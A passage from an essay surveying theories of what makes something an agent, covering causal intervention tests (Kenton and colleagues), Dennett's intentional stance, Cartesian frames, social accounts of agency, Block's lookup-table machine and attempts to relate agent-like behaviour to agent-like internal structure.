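2. Find the "terminal" arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's after we remove all of W's further effects, but stops responding after we remove all the effects of V.
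3. Wherever there is a terminal arrow from W's mechanism to V's, mark V as a decision and W as a utility.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows link them.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph to remove. If we carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, it would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese usually is. The arrow from the iciness to the policy is not terminal, as we saw with the coin toss. So D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither.

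The theories of McGregor and colleagues and of Orseau and colleagues take a system's outputs as given. The causal view improves on them by using experiments to identify which variables are decisions.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, and another is that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows. The theorem therefore applies only to systems whose agents, if they have any, are ideal. It shows that experiments can find those agents, but not that everything that passes the tests deserves to be called an agent. A real mouse might even fail the tests if, out of habit, it still turned towards the cheese's usual side when we carried it to a random square. Its policy would then respond to the cheese even though its choice had no effects, so the arrow would not be terminal.

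### What history adds to behaviour

The live mouse and the clockwork mouse have the same policy as long as nothing changes, but the live mouse learns about changes through its own senses. If we treat the whole series of trials as one long sequence of inputs and outputs, the two mice differ in their input-output behaviour, and the intervention test is just a good way to reveal the difference. The definition adds something new when the adaptation happens outside the system, in whatever produced it.

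In reinforcement learning, software adjusts a program's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the program earns more reward. The weights usually stay fixed after training. If the program's moves then begin to have different effects, it generally keeps behaving the same way, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the training process as one, because training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour.

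They treat the thermostat similarly. If we connect the thermostat to a cooling unit, it doesn't adapt, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to the metal strip, the two programs and the lookup table. The material never matters in itself, and inner organisation matters only if someone includes the inner parts among the variables.

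Now suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to weld together an exact copy of the metal-strip thermostat. Like the rock in the pipe, this copy is right for its job by accident. Its origin would have been the same if heaters cooled rooms, so it isn't an agent even together with its history, although it matches the factory-made thermostat in behaviour, inner organisation and material. A person who came into existence by chance, however, would still be an agent, because people can learn that their actions have new effects and adapt.

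A system's origins can also matter in practice. Some researchers worry that programs that recommend online content will push users towards extreme views, because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If developers built it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and, through it, the program's policy. The program would then be adapting to its own influence on people. An ordinary influence diagram looks the same whether or not the program adapts in this way.

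### Inherited agency

In a reply to the forum version of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it odd to count a system together with its creation process as an agent. A further difficulty is that almost any artefact passes the test this way. If pipes were wider, manufacturers would make bigger plugs, so a plug together with its creation process is an agent too. People do all the adapting for both the plug and the thermostat, and we learn much more from the test about those people than about either object.

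Another reader, in the comments on *Discovering Agents*, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution as the thermostat does from its designers. The co-author also suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This is closer to what people usually mean by an agent, but it removes most of what a system's history added to the definition. If a system has to learn of a change through its own inputs and respond to it, we can already tell whether it is a proper agent from its input-output behaviour over a long enough period.

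In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. One can measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it does after a change compared with before, and how many kinds of change it can cope with. They note that language models can learn some things from a prompt.

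This makes the case of fixed weights less clear. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the "delete" command on her computer now only moves files to an archive. If the chatbot then stops suggesting the command as a way to free up space, it has adapted to a change in what an action does, although its weights haven't changed. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this contextual adaptation. They build on the definition of Kenton and colleagues, but they exclude the thermostat because they don't count its designers' adaptation as its own. They also require an agent to be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes, which is a condition on its internal workings.

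### What a system must know in order to adapt

*Agency from a causal perspective* announced the result that adaptation requires a causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) contains an algorithm that recovers such a model from an agent's policies under different interventions.

The mouse illustrates the main step. Suppose we know that the cheese is usually on the right, but not how slippery the ice is. We use the ordinary floor with probability w, and otherwise a trick floor that always sends the mouse the wrong way. The mouse then ends up where it meant to go with probability pw, so going right is best only if pw is greater than 1/2. If we vary w and find that the mouse switches at w = 2/3, we can work out that p = 0.75 without measuring the ice. The algorithm finds such switching points by trying many mixtures at random and counting how often the agent makes each choice.

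So an ideal mouse's policies, taken together, contain information about how the floor works. But they don't determine how the mouse stores that information, because a lookup table with a separate entry for every floor and every position of the cheese could contain it too.

### One agent or several

Some reinforcement-learning programs consist of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high rating and a critic whose goal is accurate prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, yet the program as a whole seems to. If we leave the critic out of the list of variables, the procedure finds a single agent whose goal is the reward.

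Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain when a coarser description like the second is legitimate. The detailed model's variables and interventions must be translatable into those of the coarser model so that both models give the same results. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor-critic program meets this condition.

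They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. To test whether each country could be treated as a single agent with its own preferences, they changed the citizens' preferences and used this assumption to predict the new pollution levels. Compared with predicting no change, the assumption reduced the error by 88.6 per cent when the median vote decided, and by 95 per cent under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. It increased the error by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The simulation was only a proof of concept, but it shows how the same people can form a collective agent under one voting rule and not under another.

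The original procedure has trouble when agents share a goal. It counts a person and a robot assistant as one agent if the robot's goal is whatever the person wants. The five assumptions rule out such cases, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a variable whose mechanism always responds optimally for some utility function. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number would make everything an agent, much as the doom environment did. To exclude empty cases, they call an agent "non-trivial" only if its policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock, but it doesn't seem to exclude things that change for no purpose. A wooden door may warp in a damp climate and then open less far when pushed, so its response depends on the climate, and under a constant utility function that response is always optimal.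 Kenton and colleagues' test for terminal arrows excludes the door, because the door would warp just as much if its opening and closing had no effects.

### The choice of variables

The definition takes causation as given, along with a list of variables and a way to measure and set each one. It also seems to rely on awareness, since the mouse has to know about a change to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues can largely avoid relying on awareness by making each change last through many trials and letting the mouse learn from experience.

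The list of variables is harder to do without, because Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility is "frame-dependent", meaning that it depends on which variables the model includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If we leave out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out only correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer seems to want that kind of thermometer for its own sake. Given the variables and the ways of setting and measuring them, though, anyone who does the experiments should get the same answer.

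Somebody also has to separate the object-level variables from the mechanisms. Leventov argued that the theory provides no way to do this, and that people can change their policy after a single event, so the policy may not stay fixed even during one trial. A co-author replied in the forum discussion that repeated trials provide a natural division. In the paper's example, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Each choice and its payout are object-level variables, and whatever carries over from one round to the next belongs to the policy's mechanism.

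This works well for slot machines, which have clear rounds. For the chatbot that learned about the "delete" command, a round could be either a message or a whole conversation. If each message is a round, the chatbot changed its policy when the user told it about the command, but if the whole conversation is a round, it followed one fixed policy and the user's message was just another input. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites the remark about frames to support the broader claim that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on the choice of variables.

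## The view that agency depends on an observer's choices

Someone deciding whether a thermostat or a chatbot is an agent has to choose more than the list of variables. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that agency is a relation between a system, its surroundings and a way of describing them. On this view, whether a thermostat is an agent depends partly on how we describe it and its surroundings, just as whether a tree is to the left of a house depends on where we are standing.

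That could make agency a matter of taste, but Daniel Dennett argued that it doesn't have to.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it is mechanical or electronic. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

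Anyone can take this stance towards anything. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. We can predict from this that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives us many predictions we didn't already have. Dennett concluded that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in ways that we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by taking this stance.

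This seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to talk about what it wants. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They could predict everything that happens on Wall Street, particle by particle, without thinking of a broker as wanting to buy. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view?

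Dennett answered that the Martians could miss something real. Suppose they correctly predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as she orders 500 shares by telephone. If they don't see that countless other movements, by her or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a pattern. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

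This definition refers to neither material nor inner organisation, although Dennett thought that organisation comes in indirectly. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. If we add an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the device needs much more complicated insides and could do far fewer other jobs. But a large enough lookup table could in principle behave the same way, so the need for complicated insides limits what we can build, not what could count as a believer.

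### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained what makes a pattern real. He printed pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which made five black bars, and a computer then changed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

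We can calculate how the saving shrinks as the noise grows. Suppose each dot has a probability q of being the wrong colour. If the receiver already knows about the bars, the best code for the errors takes on average

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)] bits

Specifying the errors takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and about 730 if a quarter are. Even with a short description of the bars added, both totals are below the 900 bits needed to record the picture dot by dot, so the bars are real in both pictures. If half the dots are wrong, the errors alone take 900 bits, and the bars are no longer there, even though the same program printed the picture.

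A creature with different eyes might not notice the bars, and neither would we if someone wrote the dots out as a string of digits, but the shorter description would still exist. A pattern can therefore exist before anyone picks it out, which gives Dennett an answer to the endless regress of observers that worried Barandiaran and colleagues.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series of bars made of dots. Jones looks only at the bars and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in the dots that don't fit the bars, so he is wrong less often but has to work much harder for each prediction. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it. Dennett thought both patterns are real and there may be no fact about which is right.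 In the same way, two accounts of a person's beliefs and desires might predict her equally well, though he thought this hardly ever happens in practice.

Treating a system as an agent can make its behaviour predictable with far less computation, as Dennett showed with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell goes off. An observer can see every cell, and the rule determines everything that happens. In principle, one could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. To predict what it will do next, we could apply the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or look for its best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine,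 but a person can do it in her head.

### Boundary, source, goal and adaptation

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency but separate having a goal from adapting to it, which makes four conditions. An observer has to make a choice to judge each one, they argue, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

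The observer has to choose a boundary between the agent and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what she is doing with it. In a learning program, we could count the random-number generator and the whole neural network as the agent, or only the network's last few layers. The best policy for the agent can depend on which boundary we choose.

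To decide whether the system is the source of its actions, the observer has to choose a list of causal variables. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Explaining this difference requires a causal model like those of Kenton and colleagues.

An observer needs a principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. For example, we can say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't rule out such descriptions, since every policy is optimal for a reward that is always zero. Researchers therefore add principles of their own, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

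Finally, the observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A thermostat adapts in the sense that it behaves differently in cold and hot rooms, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes one treats as meaningful.

Since an agent must meet all four conditions, they conclude that agency depends on the frame. They describe their case as "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof for future work.

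A proof that agency depends on an observer's choices would have to show that those choices can be made independently of one another. Suppose a rock counts as the source of its movement only if we draw the boundary around the rock and the hill together, and as adapting only if we draw it around the rock alone. The rock then meets each condition in some frame but never both in the same frame. So the conditions could all depend on the frame even though the rock is not an agent in any frame.

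### A table of options and outcomes

An exact theory of the boundary already existed. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild represent each way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment by

C = (A, E, ·)

where A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of possible states of the environment, and · is a function that gives an outcome for every option and state. They call this a Cartesian frame. It covers less than the frames of Abel and colleagues, since it includes no goals. When A and E are small, it is just a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

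Garrabrant's 2020 slides, also titled *Cartesian Frames*, contain a simple example, in which a person either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and it is either rainy or sunny:

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Suppose the person can carry the umbrella in either hand, but the outcomes don't record which. The table then has three rows, and two of them are identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as one option, because choosing between them makes no difference, and they treat identical columns as one state. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if, after we merge all duplicates, we can match their rows and columns so that every entry agrees. The three-row table is equivalent to the two-row table, so both represent the same agent in the same situation.

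How many options the agent has then depends on what we record as an outcome. If we record only whether the person gets wet, the table becomes

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | dry | dry |
| No umbrella | wet | dry |

The rows still differ, and so do the columns. But if we record only the weather, both rows are "rain, sun", so they merge into one and the person no longer has a choice. If we record only the umbrella, the columns merge instead, and the weather no longer makes a difference.

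The slides also define observation using only the pattern of the table. An agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing the first in rain and the second in sun. The person in the first table can't observe the rain, because no row represents taking the umbrella only when it rains. If we add that row and one for taking the umbrella only when it is sunny, she can. This definition doesn't need the term "sensor reading", which most theories of agents take as given.

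The theory is also exact about what happens when we move the boundary. Suppose Ann decides whether to bring an umbrella, Ben independently decides whether to bring a map, and the outcome records both decisions and the weather. As a couple they have four options, and their table has four rows and two columns. If we treat Ann alone as the agent, Ben becomes part of her environment. She has two options, and her environment has four states, one for each combination of Ben's decision and the weather. If f(x, y, z) is the outcome when Ann chooses x, Ben chooses y and the weather is z, then

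for the couple: (x, y) · z = f(x, y, z)
for Ann: x · (y, z) = f(x, y, z)

Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalising a choice, and the reverse internalising it. The same eight outcomes appear in both tables.

However, nothing in a table makes the rows an agent's options. If we swap the rows and columns of the umbrella table, the weather becomes an "agent" that chooses between rain and sun, and the person becomes its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the agent can choose freely among its options, and the weather can't. They don't try to define agency. A table also leaves out how the agent chooses, so the agent's inner organisation and material are both missing.

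### Agency as a social status

So far the observer has been a single person trying to describe or predict something. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that people settle who is an agent through their interactions with one another, and that agency is not a property of an individual system.

Timaite and Castelle borrow an account from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability concerns how others respond, such as by praising or blaming someone, or by holding that she has a right or a duty to act as she did. They compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any kind of accountability.

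When a self-driving car has an accident, laws and customs determine whether the person behind the wheel, the manufacturer or the car is responsible, and those laws and customs can change while the car stays the same. Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to act within certain limits. Following earlier sociologists, they call this the social licensing of agency. They also suspect that companies have a motive to describe their products as agents, since some of the blame for a failure might then fall on the product.

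They are right that no amount of examining the car would show who is answerable. Their further claim, that agency is meaningless without reference to social accountability, is much harder to accept. A fox stalking a rabbit is accountable to nobody, yet we predict its movements by assuming that it wants to eat.

It seems more likely that "agent" has two connected uses, one for things that pursue goals and one for parties that others hold to account. An authority decides who gets a driving licence, but it first tests whether the applicant can drive. Similarly, a society deciding which machines to hold accountable would have reason to ask what they can control and anticipate.

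### From "relative" to "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a reference frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to those choices. A person might count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously propose. Even where the answer varies between frames, some frames may be better than others.

The velocity of a passenger on a train is relative too, but we can convert it from one frame to another. The difference between two passengers' velocities is the same whether measured from the train or the platform, and if the train moves at a constant velocity, the same laws of motion hold in both frames. A comparable theory of agency would need a rule for converting descriptions from one frame to another, and something that stays the same in every frame.

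Cartesian frames give a rule for moving the agent's boundary from the couple to Ann. Anyone who knows how the couple's options divide into Ann's and Ben's can convert the couple's table into Ann's, and the function f doesn't change. The rule covers only options and outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and utilities to future work, so we can't use the rule to work out what Ann wants from what the couple wants.

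Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, offers another candidate, the conservation of information. She says a system behaves as if it had a goal when many starting states lead to a few final ones, so its entropy falls. Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through only from right to left, and eventually all the gas is on the left.

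Suppose the gas has 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side. There are 2¹⁰⁰ starting arrangements and only one final one, so the gas loses 100 bits of information about where its molecules began. An observer who ignores the demon can describe the gas as having the goal of gathering on the left, and will predict its behavior well. But the demon's memory holds the missing 100 bits. If we include the demon in the system, the entropy stays the same and the goal disappears. The laws of physics are reversible, so no information is lost overall, wherever we draw the boundary.

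This is closer to the kind of law we wanted, because it relates what observers find inside different boundaries. But the law is about entropy, and a fall in entropy doesn't reliably indicate a goal. A puddle's entropy falls when it freezes, so by Samengo's definition the puddle has the goal of turning into ice. She accepts that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, appears to be enough for an observer to ascribe agency.

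The comparison with velocity also fails because some descriptions of agency are better than others. In mechanics, the frames of the platform and the steadily moving train are equally good, and we choose between them for convenience. But saying that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world is a worse description than saying that a broker wants to buy shares. So if some rule can rank frames of agency, the choice between them is less arbitrary than the choice between train and platform. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could turn Dennett's idea into such a rule by selecting frames for their power to predict or explain, but they say it is unclear which rules are defensible.

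Samengo proposes choosing a description by weighing the effort of using it against the errors it causes. If the demon doesn't work on weekends, "the gas wants to gather on the left" is wrong two days a week, and we may do better to include the demon in our description. But how much an error or a long calculation matters depends on the observer, as it did for Jones and Brown.

Millhouse (2021, *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*) proposed a test that depends less on the observer's interests. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can do the interpreting. For example, a program could match the successive states of a rock with the moves of a famous chess game, but it would have to contain a list of the moves. A program that reads the moves of the chess computer in the Game of Life needs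 only a description of how the computer represents them.

Another proposal, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is that talk of goals should unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. "It wants food" covers all of these cases, but no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. In the metal-strip thermostat, the bending of the strip explains every movement of the switch, so attributing a goal to the thermostat unifies nothing further. An observer has to know how a system works inside to apply this rule.

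## The view that what is inside must count

Under that rule, we look inside the thermostat for evidence of whether describing it as having goals would tell us anything more. Some philosophers go further and hold that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in whether they think, because they produce their behaviour in different ways. Ned Block called this view psychologism and defended it with the example of an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies.

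### A conversation written in advance

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, turned this into the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could find. On his definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He left out the judge because judges are easily fooled, and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone had defined a "sensible" reply. He required only a capacity because paralysed people can be intelligent although they never reply.

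This definition survives the usual objections to behaviourism. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's lines are all sensible. To keep that party's character consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because anything clever it says, such as a pun, was thought of by a programmer.

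Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The machine's main fault, though, is its simple information processing, not its borrowing. Block added in a footnote that the same machine would be just as stupid if it had come together by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple. His objection therefore concerns inner organisation, not history or material. He claimed only that some ways of producing the behaviour don't count as intelligent, so he would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but reasoned by quite different methods.

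### How fast the table grows

Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the programmers store only one reply to each remark, the number of possible conversations depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but the table still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ entries for the last reply alone. Each new remark multiplies the number of entries by 10¹⁵, so by the judge's sixth remark there are more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

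A system that works out its replies does not have this problem. Specifying one of 10¹⁵ sentences takes about 50 bits, so the 50 sentences a judge might type in an hour fit into 2,500 bits, about as much as 300 letters of ordinary text.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful estimate. He let the judge type up to 85 words at a time, nearly all of them from the 10,000 most common, and found that the table would need entries for about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different remarks at every turn. The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides one Planck length long, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. He also ruled out shortcuts, such as letting the machine store the judge's name and insert it in later replies. This would remove an enormous number of entries, but the programmers would have begun to write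 an ordinary program rather than a lookup table.

Nobody could build the table, but whether that matters depends on how strong the definition is meant to be. If intelligence is defined as the capacity for sensible replies, an imaginary machine that has this capacity but lacks intelligence is enough to refute the definition. If the claim is only that anything in the real world that converses well for an hour is intelligent, the table is not a counterexample, because it will never exist. McDermott cites Copeland and Proudfoot, who think Turing made only this weaker claim.

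The size of the table also makes behaviour good evidence of what is inside a machine. When a machine of ordinary size talks sensibly for an hour on any subject, we can be confident that it isn't looking up whole conversations. Block was less sure, noting that many people are bored and inattentive in conversation, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with far fewer entries and some tricks. McDermott answered that no one has ever found tricks that come close to achieving this.

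One obvious repair is to require that the system's resources not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block heard this proposal from Daniel Dennett and replied that it restricts the internal processing, so anyone who adopts it already accepts that the inside matters. The right limit is also hard to set. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail, since our brains may use methods that work only because our problems are short. If it only has to postpone the growth for long enough, some version of the table may pass.

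### What the table lacks

Block said that the machine lacks a certain richness of processing, but admitted he couldn't say much about what this richness is. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, is more definite, arguing that thinking requires later states to develop out of earlier ones. Suppose you tell Aunt Bertha that the bridge is closed, and ten minutes later you ask her the way to the station. Your news changed her beliefs, and they now shape her answer. If you told the machine instead, its answer would already have been in the table before the conversation started, and your news would affect only which entry it reached.

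The table lacks the right pattern of causes, so a functionalist can reject it without giving up functionalism. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think common sense already requires such a pattern, because we all expect people's beliefs to grow out of their earlier beliefs and what has happened to them since.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a similar requirement for agents. Some systems only pass information on, perhaps amplified, while others transform it by a fixed rule, which may use a memory. Kagan and colleagues argue that a system can be an agent only if the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity. They apply this condition to both nerve cells and silicon. A program that learns would meet it, but a lookup table that reproduces the program's outputs would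 not.

However, a change of rule is hard to separate from a change of memory, as with the chatbot that learned about the "delete" command. We can describe any learning program as a fixed rule applied to its entire history, so we have to decide which parts of a system hold its rule before we can apply the condition.

McDermott defends the table by supposing that someone has written a program that really models a human mind. A computer could work out the program's reply to every possible conversation in advance and store the results, with nobody inventing any dialogue. Programmers often speed up small calculations this way. McDermott argues that if the original program has mental states, we should grant them to the optimised version too, so we cannot dismiss the table without further argument. This assumes that optimising a program never removes what made it a thinker. Braddon-Mitchell and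 Jackson deny this. On their account, later thoughts develop out of earlier ones while the computer fills the table, but not when somebody uses it.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, gives a fuller defence of the view that a lookup table can have a mind. He imagines a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets that replaces someone's brain and communicates with the body by radio. The computer finds the present state of the senses in the first column, sends the body the signal in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Pelczar argues that believing and other cognitive properties are input-output properties of whatever governs the body, and people who hold this kind of view say that the spreadsheets have a mind. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson acknowledge that Block's opposite verdict rests on intuition, but they trust the intuition because the case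 resembles familiar ones, such as a person who can give square roots only by consulting a printed table.

These arguments are about intelligence, and it is less clear whether what is inside matters for goals. Few people would say that our thermostat wants the room to be warm when a chip program runs it but not when a lookup table does. But in a more complicated system like the charger robot, an engineer can disable one flag to stop the robot from seeking its charger, and it will still keep track of where the charger is. If a table controlled the robot, no single part would correspond to the goal, and the engineer would have to rewrite every entry in which the goal made a difference. This is a reason to require, as Lewis's method allows, that a belief and a goal be states of separate parts.

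### When agent-like behaviour needs agent-like parts

Block's example shows that the right behaviour doesn't logically require the right parts, but it might still require them under realistic conditions. In 2022 the researcher John Wentworth described this question as a problem to be solved by a theorem, and Scott Garrabrant summed it up as whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

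*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, by the leader of a small research project in early 2024, explains what such a theorem might look like. The "agent-like parts" are a model of the world that improves with observation, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. The proposal has four steps:

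1. Run every policy in a class in every environment in another class.
2. Discard the policies that perform badly.
3. Discard the policies whose descriptions are longer than some limit.
4. Ask how agent-like the remaining policies are inside.

Here a policy comes with internal states, so two policies can behave alike but differ in structure. The environments must be varied, because otherwise a policy may succeed with a simple trick. For example, if they are all mazes without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always finds the exit without planning.

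The third step is there to remove lookup tables. For any policy that performs well, there is a table that performs equally well, so without a limit on length the theorem would be false. Because tables grow so fast, a limit on length eventually excludes them. But if the limit is too strict, it excludes every good policy, since a ten-line program can do only so much. The author therefore sets the limit high enough to admit at least one real agent, and hopes to find a function f such that

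degree of agent structure ≥ f(description length, running time, shortfall from ideal performance)

Someone who knew a program's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed could then put a lower bound on how agent-like it is. So far this is a plan and not yet even a conjecture, because the most important terms, including "agent structure", are still undefined. The author would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

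The limit on length may not exclude the table if "length" means the length of the shortest program that could produce it, because a short program can print a very long table, as in McDermott's story of the optimised mind. The limit has to apply to what the system stores, which is a fact about its inside.

Another way to exclude lookup tables is to require that a policy perform well in environments beyond those it was built for. A table has no rows for situations its makers left out, whereas a planner may handle them. This requirement can exclude any particular table, but for every finite list of environments and finite length of time, a larger table covers them all.

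The web page *Agent*, which sets out a research group's account of agency, argues informally for one of the parts, a model. Actions that improve matters in one environment make them worse in another, so a system that reliably improves matters in many environments must use information to work out which one it is in. From this, the page infers that the system must have some kind of model. The argument is convincing that such a system must use information, but it doesn't establish that the system must have a model. The thermostat succeeds in many different rooms by responding to one reading, and it contains nothing we would ordinarily call a model of the room.

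### A world model recovered from choices

In 2025 Richens and colleagues published a theorem that bears on this gap. They claim that sufficiently general agents contain world models. The idea is similar to the mouse on ice, where the point at which the mouse changed its mind revealed how slippery the floor was, except that here we vary the agent's goal and keep its surroundings fixed.

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with an unknown probability p. We give the robot the goal of either pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. A robot that chooses well presses the button that gives it the better chance. If k is 0 and the door opens fairly often, the robot presses blue, and if k is 99 it presses red. We raise k by one at a time until the robot switches from blue to red. The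 switch comes at the median number of openings, which always differs from 100p by at most 1. So if the robot switches at k = 70, we know that p is between 0.69 and 0.71.

With n pushes, a perfect robot's choices give p to within 1/n. Goals with more pushes therefore give a more precise estimate, while a goal with a single push shows only whether the door opens more than half the time. A robot that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. The method assumes that the robot will accept any goal of this form and pursue it well, and that p stays the same.

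As with the mouse, though, we recovered p from the policy alone, and a lookup table could have the same policy. So the robot may have no part that represents p, and no planner that uses one. In this sense, the theorem is about input-output behaviour, despite the word "contain".

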